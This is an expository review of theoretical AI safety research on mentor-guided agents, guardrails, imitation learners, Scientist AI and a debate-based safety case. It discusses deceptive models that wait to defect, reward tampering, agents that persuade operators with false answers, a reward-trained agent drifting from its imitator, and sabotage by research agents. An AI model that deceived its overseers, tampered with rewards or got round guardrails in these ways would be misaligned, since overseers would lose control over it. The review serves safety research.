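The agenda is far from present-day AI, and Kosoy's guarantees may never apply to a real system if companies build algorithms that don't meet her criteria. In a reply quoted in Byrnes's essay, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing regret, on average over some natural prior. She thinks this is true of deep reinforcement learning too, although nobody can yet describe the prior or the rate at which regret vanishes. Christiano said much the same about gradient descent in 2018. If they are right, the theory already covers real systems in principle, but nobody can calculate how many errors to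 expect without knowing the prior and the rate. Kosoy gives the theory of deep learning a lower priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more powerful.

Computation is a second obstacle. With traps, even approximately optimal planning over a few simple hypotheses is NP-hard. Kosoy's strategy is to ask first what an agent could learn with unlimited computing power, then look for algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, and finally look for ones fast enough for a rich class of hypotheses. She also hopes to find a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to describe the real world, and still allows efficient planning. The 2026 hardness results suggest that such a prior will need a lot of special structure.

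In 2018, Jessica Taylor argued that a mentor who acts sensibly alone may not do so after an AI has changed the situation. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to someone who doesn't understand reactors, that person may well make a fatal mistake. Kosoy agreed that the problem was real and suggested that the mentor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the AI would have to continue as the mentor might have written it. Since the mentor would not build a reactor without an explanation of how it works, the AI would not either. This would make the AI's plans transparent, but Kosoy had no formal analysis of the idea. She also acknowledged that a human cannot be ready to take over at every moment from a system that acts very quickly.

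A more basic objection is that regret is the wrong standard in a world with traps. A critic of the 2018 agenda argued that people avoid disasters such as nuclear war by thinking ahead, and that an AI should act on a good prior, as AIXI does, without a guarantee for every environment in a broad class. Kosoy answered that an unfounded fear could paralyse such an agent, as a dogmatic prior paralyses AIXI. She also thought a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents succeed in our world. She suggested that our world is favourable, in that people usually learn enough to recognise a trap before they reach it. The critic doubted this, and Kosoy has not turned it into a theorem.

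Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the agenda will lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution will arrive in time. In 2023 she wrote that most of the work still lay ahead. In a later review of her report, she added that a shortage of competent researchers was still the bottleneck, because there were more open problems ready than people to work on them.

One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* called both the agenda and Hutter's work underrated. The reviewer noted that many people hope AI systems will automate alignment research, but few have thought hard about what those systems should work on, and suggested Kosoy's problems as a good candidate. Another reader thought safety work based on AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automated research.

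Marcus Ogren, who disclosed that he is married to Kosoy, argued that the agenda could be valuable even if nobody completes it. He thought it far more likely to give other researchers warnings of unknown pitfalls, or separate tools, than to produce a provably aligned AI.

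## 2019 to 2022: Cohen and Hutter's cautious agents

Kosoy's theorem on delegation covers only finite environments. Michael Cohen, then at Oxford, and Marcus Hutter wanted similar protection for universal agents, which may never see the same situation twice. With various co-authors, they published four papers on the problem between 2019 and 2022. The first three concern agents that seek reward, and the fourth concerns an agent that only imitates a human.

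### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) used a physical arrangement to remove an agent's incentive to seize power and tamper with its reward. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI plans only for the reward of the current episode, and the door can open only after that episode has ended. Its output can therefore affect the outside world only after the reward is settled, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase that reward.

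In some episodes a second human, the mentor, chooses the actions. BoMAI is more likely to hand over an episode when it expects to learn more from it about the world or the mentor. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, there is a limit to how much it can learn, so handovers become rare. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expected it to do far better but did not prove this.

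The safety argument depends on BoMAI's beliefs about its reward. In one world model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter later. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit all of BoMAI's experience. Under the second, BoMAI has a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that will eventually change the stored number.

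Cohen and colleagues therefore chose a prior that favours the first kind of model. Each model may use unlimited memory between episodes, when it can update its representation of the outside world. During an episode, each model has a fixed number of memory cells, and each additional cell multiplies the model's prior weight by a constant below one. If the constant is one half, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

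The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which rewards depend on the outside effects of the current episode needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches one as the penalty grows more severe. The assumption is about memory use during an episode, not simplicity in general. It is plausible, because tracking the room and the world should take more memory than tracking the room alone, but the evidence is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

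The theorem also doesn't bound how long "eventually" takes, and BoMAI could plan with a harmful model until then. It doesn't guarantee true answers either. The agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that it might do so with a false answer. They considered this failure safe enough to fix by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal.

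### Why curiosity kills

BoMAI leaves exploration to a human. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter, proves a theorem about agents that explore for themselves. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments either causes the event or reaches a point after which it never again has a recognisable chance to do so.

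The proof relies on a lemma that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose it has pressed a red button five times and will never press it again. Some computable world is identical so far, but there a sixth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it never presses the button in the second one either, and it permanently falls short of the best value there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press a sixth time. The same argument then requires a seventh press, and so on. It also applies to any plan of fixed length that the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out.

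If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is about one in 23,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. It can avoid this only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitation. A chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated in the ordinary sense, but a person or an autopilot in that position has lost a great deal of freedom. The paper notes that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous.

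As a child, one author wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

AIXI, by contrast, can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In the paper's example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent starts with even odds that this second action will ever give a reward. Trying it once at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, so the agent tries it. If a try at step 100 fails, the agent puts the chance of any future reward from that action at about 1%, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The paper calls it reasonable to stop exploring at that point.

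It also proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by deferring to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never defers. Kosoy's agent acts alone only in ways the mentor might act in the same state, but Mentee isn't restricted in this way. When it isn't exploring, it maximises expected reward, so if its beliefs about a plan are too optimistic, it may attempt that plan even if no mentor would consider it.

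### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) dealt with such plans by changing how the agent evaluates them. The agent ranks its world models by current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then scores each policy by its lowest expected reward across those models and chooses the policy with the highest score.

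An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it too has a mentor. At every step it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. In the limit it gets at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never defers.

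The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Suppose nobody has ever opened two particular valves of a chemical plant together. The agent's hypotheses include an altered copy of the true world that behaves identically until both valves are open and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, the altered copy keeps a substantial probability as long as the true world does, and a pessimistic enough agent includes it when computing the worst case. Opening both valves therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

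Leike and Hutter had used a similar "hell" world to trap AIXI in an arbitrary policy. Here the threat usefully discourages the agent from trying new things, and the mentor can still show it that something new is safe.

Cohen and Hutter's bound is

P(the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior weight of the doctored world. Nobody has to describe the event or know that it is bad. It need only be simple enough to recognise for the agent's class of models to include the doctored world. But w may be tiny. If it is one in a million, keeping the risk below one in 1,000 requires a β of 0.999999999. With β at 95%, the bound guarantees nothing unless w is above 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggested letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would usually raise the weight of the true world.

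The theorem applies to welcome novelties as well as disasters, so the agent leaves both to the mentor. The agent can still outperform the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and heads gives twice as much reward as tails. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

The same example shows a gap in the guarantee. Suppose an observer is testing whether the coin is fair. If the mentor made every toss, the observer would probably never become 99% sure of a bias, but with the agent, the observer is certain to become that sure. The theorem allows this as long as the mentor makes the final toss. Similarly, an agent could bring a plant to a state where the mentor's next ordinary action causes an accident, as in Taylor's example of the half-built nuclear reactor.

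### Acting only where the models agree

The last design uses no reward. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) wanted a learner whose actions lead to the same kind of events as a human demonstrator's would. Earlier theorems on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, but Cohen and colleagues allowed no restarts, even in training. Their example is a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client.

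The imitator has a list of models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight. In each round it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
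3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose, and updates the weights on the answer.

Suppose the demonstrator operates a chemical tank. Every hour she holds the pressure 80% of the time and vents it 20% of the time. She never dumps the contents into the river. The imitator has three hypotheses:

- The true model, with a weight of 0.2, gives exactly these probabilities.
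- A mistaken model, with a weight of 0.3, predicts that she always holds.
- A deceptive model, with a weight of 0.5, matches the true one for 999 rounds and predicts in round 1,000 that she will dump.

With α = 0.001, the imitator behaves like this:

| Rounds | Models it keeps | Hold | Vent | Dump | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 until she vents when asked | all three | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
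| From then to 999 | true, deceptive | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | true, deceptive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| From 1,001 | true | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The mistaken model lasts about 25 rounds and leads to about five questions. After that, the deceptive model has 71% of the weight and keeps it until round 1,000. A learner that followed its most probable model would then dump the tank. This imitator's two models don't agree on any action, so it asks her. She holds or vents, and that one answer eliminates the deceptive model.

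The protection works only while the imitator keeps the true model. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of ever dropping it is at most α divided by the model's prior weight, which gives a bound of 0.5% here. The imitator would drop it only if the first 30 answers were all "hold", which happens about 0.1% of the time.

A second theorem limits the questions. If θ is the probability of asking in a given round, then

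expected sum of θ³ over all rounds ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where w is now the prior weight of the true model. The number of questions need not be finite. A learner that asked with probability 1/√t in round t would satisfy a bound of this kind, yet it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million rounds and never stop. But the questions must become ever rarer. For the tank the limit is about 4 × 10¹¹, while the actual sum is about 1.2. Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues called this dependence disappointing and didn't know whether it could be improved.

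The third theorem limits how much the imitator can raise the probability of an unlikely bad event, compared with leaving the demonstrator in control. While the imitator keeps the true model, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than she would. If we include the chance that it asks her and she takes the action, the total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would have been under her control. These factors multiply over many rounds, and the limit on questions limits their product. If she would never cause the event, the imitator won't either, apart from the small chance that it drops the true model.

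The guarantee is very weak for events that are merely improbable, because the bound shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator. Over 1,000 rounds of the tank example, the bound is informative only for events whose probability under her own behaviour is below about 10 to the power of −320,000.

In a small simulation, the algorithm did far better than its bounds. It imitated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million models of her. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The algorithm asked her 487 times per run on average, and no client left. The theorem's limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

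All the results assume realizability. The assumption is more plausible for imitation than for universal agents, because a computer can be larger than the demonstrator it models. Cohen and colleagues still thought some mismatch between a real person and any computational model was inevitable.

### The debate of 2021

Cohen announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in February 2021 in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the post, which drew 123 comments, he argued that his imitator limits what a deceptive model can achieve.

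Christiano's main concern was how many questions the learner would have to ask. Suppose there are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one unknown decision, all the false hypotheses imply that the same disastrous action is right. At each of the others, a single false hypothesis implies that the right action is wrong. The learner can't tell which kind of decision it faces, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, whereas the mixture bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a human was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

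Cohen agreed that no algorithm could avoid this in the worst case, and that his own bound was worse still, but he doubted that the worst case was realistic. He argued that almost any early observation, such as a paragraph of text, would rule out models holding at least half of the competing weight, so the true model's share would grow quickly at first. Only models that could imitate a human well would remain after this stage. The important quantity would then be the ratio of the deceptive models' weight to the true model's, and he didn't think an overhead proportional to that ratio was prohibitive.

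Christiano was less sure. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he would not be surprised if an honest one took 100 bits more than a deceptive one. The ratio would then be about 2¹⁰⁰, and the number of questions might be that large too. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter. He argued that a deceptive model has to compute the truth and also compute when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be shorter on its own. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. He added that if Cohen were right, nobody would need the new algorithm, because the simplest model would already be honest. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

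Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when deceptive models would err. Cohen expected many of them to err at the same few valuable moments, so that one question would eliminate many at once. Christiano thought competent ones would avoid moments when a question was likely. He argued that with a billion such models and a budget of a billion questions, people would lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity for harm was worth. Cohen replied that the learner doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because disagreement among the models triggers the question. Hubinger suggested that the deceptive models might all wait until the learner had dropped the true one. Cohen answered that a low enough α makes this very unlikely.

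A commenter, Koen Holtman, gave an example of how too large an α can make the imitator unsafe. With ten billion equally weighted models and an α of one in 10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, and the true one is probably not among them. If those 10,000 all predict the same harmful action in the same round, the imitator can take it without asking the operator. With an α below one in ten billion, the imitator keeps every model, including the true one, and asks. But choosing α safely requires an estimate of the true model's weight, and Cohen and colleagues had no general advice on how to get one.

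Kosoy, who noted that her own earlier work used the same method, sketched an algorithm for yes-or-no decisions that needs fewer questions. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malign ones together have at most ε. The learner acts if one answer has more weight than the other by a margin above ε, since the malign hypotheses can't account for that difference, or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other answer. Otherwise it asks. Early questions each remove about half of the remaining weight, and later ones each remove at least one hypothesis, so the total is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If δ is one in a billion and ε is one in a million, that is about 1,000 questions instead of a billion.

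Christiano accepted this for humans who always give the same answer in the same situation, but in the same discussion he listed problems that remained open. He thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. An efficient learner would probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and running enough of them to detect disagreement could multiply the computation it needed by the same ratio. And if many AI systems became uncertain at once, they might all stop to ask.

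Hubinger first objected that Cohen had avoided the problem by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner. Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which may well select a deceptive model. Hubinger withdrew the objection and said he was now much more excited about the work, but he still thought most of the danger came from how real training differs from Bayesian updating. Gradient descent doesn't keep a weighted list of models whose disagreement could trigger a question. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they might all be deceptive.

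Cohen claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. He thought neural networks were a harder case because they lack error bounds. Kosoy regarded that lack as a separate problem, which better theory might solve. She also noted that the method restricts only a hypothesis's predictions, and that a malign hypothesis might do harm through the physical side effects of its computation. Cohen agreed that this was worth noting.

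Cohen later defended his main view at length, with Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one Christiano made in 2016 and one by Hubinger and colleagues. In an earlier version, they wrote that most of these arguments involve some subroutine that hijacks the imitator for its own ends, and they find each such story implausible. Their defence relies on a judgment about which hypotheses training is likely to favour, a question Cohen and Christiano had disagreed about in 2021.

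## 2023 to 2026: new guarantees and what they would deliver

Kosoy's and Cohen's learners decide when to ask for help using a weighted list of hypotheses, which is far too long to compute with for a realistic world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues replaced the list with a measure of similarity. Their learner asks the mentor when its situation is unlike those in which the mentor has already shown it what to do.

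### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, and in every round the learner either acts or asks the mentor for help. It never sees its payoff, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so it learns only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that reusing the mentor's action from another input raises the risk of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. If L is 2, reusing an action from an input 0.01 away raises the risk by at most two percentage points.

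This assumption is not enough by itself. If the share of rounds in which a learner asks questions falls to zero as the number of rounds T grows, its worst-case probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It must guess in at least 90% of the sections, and on average half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0025%, so with about 450,000 of them, the learner has a one-in-77,000 chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe.

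The coin tosses make the mentor's policy too irregular to learn, so the positive result assumes that the policy belongs to a known class that ordinary online algorithms could learn. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension (a weaker condition, which thresholds meet) and the adversary controls only a spread-out distribution over inputs.

The algorithm has two parts. A standard online learner weights the policies in the class by how well they have predicted the mentor's actions, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, the algorithm also looks for a similar input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, which limits the harm from each mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that the gap between the mentor's and the learner's chances of surviving the whole run shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms,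 while the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one dimension (n = 1) and a million rounds (T = 10^6), the gap is about 0.01 and the learner asks about 100,000 questions. With ten dimensions, the gap is about 0.5 and the learner asks in 72% of the rounds.

A learner may avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues added rewards and traps. Regret now compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner that falls into a trap keeps losing reward for the rest of the run. The earlier algorithm works unchanged. Because it never observes payoffs, its bound holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one that measures how far an action diverts the learner from the states the mentor would have reached.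 One diversion can lose at most T rounds of reward, so the regret is at most about T times a bound that shrinks to zero.

Unlike Kosoy's theorem on delegation, the result covers infinitely many states. However, it guarantees only that the learner will nearly match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre mentor. Average regret also falls very slowly, as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 10 dimensions, it takes about 10⁴⁴ rounds to reach 0.01, ignoring constants.

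Similarity is also hard to measure. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, the learner must treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

### Declining to act

A mentor may not always be available. Liaw and Plaut (2025) give the learner a ready-made policy that works on familiar inputs and let it either follow that policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

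Two impossibility results concern how cautious a learner should be. A learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But if every input lies at distance T from the familiar one, no learner can do well, because a single trial might lose about LT points and never trying might forgo T points.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever an input is further than ln T from the familiar input. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and acts in each until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

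The algorithm still learns from its own mistakes, and it accepts larger ones in longer runs because it has more time to make up the loss. With L = 1, a single mistake can lose almost 14 points in a run of a million rounds and almost 28 in a run of a trillion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model can be repaired if T is large enough. The theorem therefore does not protect a learner from falling into the pit, since no amount of time would repair that error.

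### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a guardrail, a separate system that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, whereas the committee's highest estimate of the danger can't be lower than the correct one.

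The guardrail doesn't have to listen to every conceivable theory. It keeps those with enough weight, by the same rule as Cohen's imitation learner of 2021, and the bound is

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory it keeps.

As with the imitator, the chance of ever dropping the true theory is at most α divided by that theory's prior weight, where α sets how much weight a theory needs to be kept. If the true theory is never dropped, the bound holds in every round, even if the data depend on the agent's past actions. Suppose the guardrail keeps three theories, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, which put the risk of an action at 0.1%, 1% and 40%. The weighted average is 4.4%, so a guardrail that used the average and allowed risks up to 5% would let the action through. This guardrail blocks the action because its bound is the highest of the three estimates, 40%.

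Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. The rewards depend on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 possible theories. For the theorem to guarantee a valid bound 95% of the time, α must be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With moderate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had an even chance of causing an explosion.

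Even with a perfect estimate of each action's risk, someone must still choose how much risk to allow. A guardrail that used the true theory and allowed risks of up to 10% per action still let the agent die often, because 25 actions at 10% risk would kill it 93% of the time.

The bound is also relevant to tampering. One theory may predict harm itself, and another only whether someone records harm. Their predictions match while the records are accurate, so a small enough α keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Bengio and colleagues list six problems to solve before practical use, including limiting overcaution, computing the weights, and stopping an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

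### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers already use a simpler safeguard. When they train a language model on human feedback, they penalise it for drifting from the original model, which only predicts text. They usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra log loss from using the original model to predict the new model's behaviour. A limit of 10 nats lets the new model settle on a course of action to which the original model gave a probability of about one in 22,000.

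If the predictor were a trusted person, this would rule out anything she would never do, because the penalty would be infinite. But the predictor only imitates her, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a good imitator can't give the same protection. A Bayesian mixture must allow for the possibility that she will behave unexpectedly in a new situation. One of its hypotheses is that she acts normally until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Her behavior before the event provides no evidence against this hypothesis.

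The inequality behind the mixture bound now helps the agent. The mixture always gives a hypothesis at least its weight, so an agent that waits for the event and then follows this hypothesis incurs a single limited penalty, however long it continues. By the theorem, that penalty is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the event, the agent's goal and one further quantity, which depends on the history. More training data barely helps. Some events are no longer unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest one that still is grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

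Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and also served as the predictor, from which the agent could diverge by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few messages, after which staying silent used little more. With 10 nats, it had moderate success in moving towards silence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real conversation in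 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but not of the people the model imitates.

The experiment shows that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test the theory's claim that the most rewarding policies are simple, and the failure it produced, silence, is harmless.

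The proposed remedy is to use Cohen's 2021 imitator as the predictor. Unless it drops the true model of the person, it never gives an action a higher probability than she does. Staying within 10 nats of the imitator therefore means staying within 10 nats of her, and anything she would never do again carries an infinite penalty. The agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting. No one knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of networks as a substitute where catastrophes are possible.

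### Scientist AI

The system that estimates harm for a guardrail must not have goals that its estimates could advance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One way to keep it free of goals is to train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world.

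Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the most developed argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Many of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Their design first relabels the training data. If a web page contains the claim X, the dataset records that the page's author wrote X, and treats whether X is true as an unknown for the predictor to estimate. The dataset may record measurements and proofs as facts.

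This addresses the problem Christiano raised in 2016, that a learner may give the answer its trainer would have written down instead of the correct one. Users could ask about X itself rather than what people say about it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to show whether the distinction carries over to subjects where the data contain few direct facts. They specify what the relabelling must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it.

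Training must then ignore what happens as a result of the predictor's answers. Developers may not reward a version of the predictor, or choose it over another, because its forecasts led to good outcomes. They may add later observations to the dataset for a new training run. For this process the paper proves that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with a guardrail, it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

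The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the case depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way over many questions, and that C is small because training does not reward that pattern. These arguments are plausible for errors that arise separately, but a deceptive hypothesis could produce all the coordinated errors from one internal goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the pattern would be rare whatever caused it. But Christiano suggested in 2021 that an honest model might take 100 bits more to describe than a deceptive one. If so, deceptive predictors would not be rare among those that predict well, and R would be large.

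The bound also does not cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse, hostile inputs, or agents that people build around the predictor. It measures danger by the best estimate available from the data, and that estimate may miss a hazard.

### Online training in a safety case

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to show where theorems could fit into a complete argument that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI company that uses an agent slightly better than people to do AI research. The paper sketches an argument that the agent will not sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results.

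The company trains the agent through debate. One copy breaks its answer down into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge settles the final sub-question. In use, the agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a report, and the company then resets the data centre. The argument has four steps:

| Claim | Support in the sketch |
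|---|---|
| The agent has learned to debate well | A proof that good, efficient debaters exist, and signs that training has levelled off. No method yet shows that the agent isn't holding back strong moves. |
| Good debaters give mostly correct answers | A proof about the debate rules, and trials of human judges. The sketch has no evidence yet that small errors in probabilities leave the outcome unchanged. |
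| The error rate stays low in use | Continued online training, with checks that the company has set it up properly. |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | An argument from the sealed data centre, the resets and the limited range of tasks. |

The third step is online training, in which debates continue on every answer and action and the company regularly retrains the agent on the results. This step relies on Christiano's argument that retraining limits the total loss in low-stakes settings. He assumes an accurate training signal, which the first two steps have to supply.

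The fourth step is necessary because the error rate is an average. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, says that online training gives an average-case regret bound and that single errors could still occur. If the agent takes 10,000 actions before a reset and 0.1% of them are wrong, it makes about ten errors. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that each is as harmful as it could be, so the setting is safe only if a disaster would take well over ten bad actions. In a high-stakes setting, one bad action could be enough, and this part of the argument fails.

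AISI asks whether something like online training could work on candidate actions before the system carries one out, whether a system could decline unsafe questions while its regret stays bounded, and whether researchers can use learning theory to detect that training has stopped short of the best strategies. AISI also lists Kosoy's search for a prior that allows efficient planning, so that proofs apply to agents that can run on real hardware.

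*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism, arguing that alignment safety cases have moved away from the engineering practice they borrow from. In safety-critical industries, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI safety cases tend to justify a finished system at deployment. This objection only partly applies to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the agent and how to keep correcting it in use. But the sketch starts from one threat, sabotage by the agent, rather than from a survey of everything that could go wrong.

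### What the authors expect from a guarantee

None of these researchers claims to have a theorem that would make a present-day system safe. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They see their result as perhaps the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and gradually stop needing help in an unknown world where errors may be permanent. They have in mind settings where people already supervise machines, such as robotic surgery, where a surgeon can take over. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

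Bengio's 2024 guardrail would be useful because it only has to judge the action being considered, whereas nobody can test a system on every possible input. Cohen and colleagues make a stronger claim for their constraint. If the imitator can be approximated faithfully, the constraint could stop even a superhuman planner from attempting anything that the people being imitated never attempt. They expect the constraint to reduce the planner's ability somewhat, leaving its performance "decently-superhuman" but not the best possible.

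The claims for Scientist AI are the most ambitious, because its predictor is meant to be both safe and accurate enough for scientific work. Bengio and colleagues limit their formal argument to one component and leave the agent built around it for later, whereas Kosoy wants a theory that could support a proof of alignment for a whole agent.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case from their sketch today. They would combine it with independent evidence, such as behavioural tests and studies of the model's internals, so that the whole argument might hold even if each part has flaws. They also expect the theory to be useful if AI systems do most alignment research, because people will still have to judge the solutions those systems propose.
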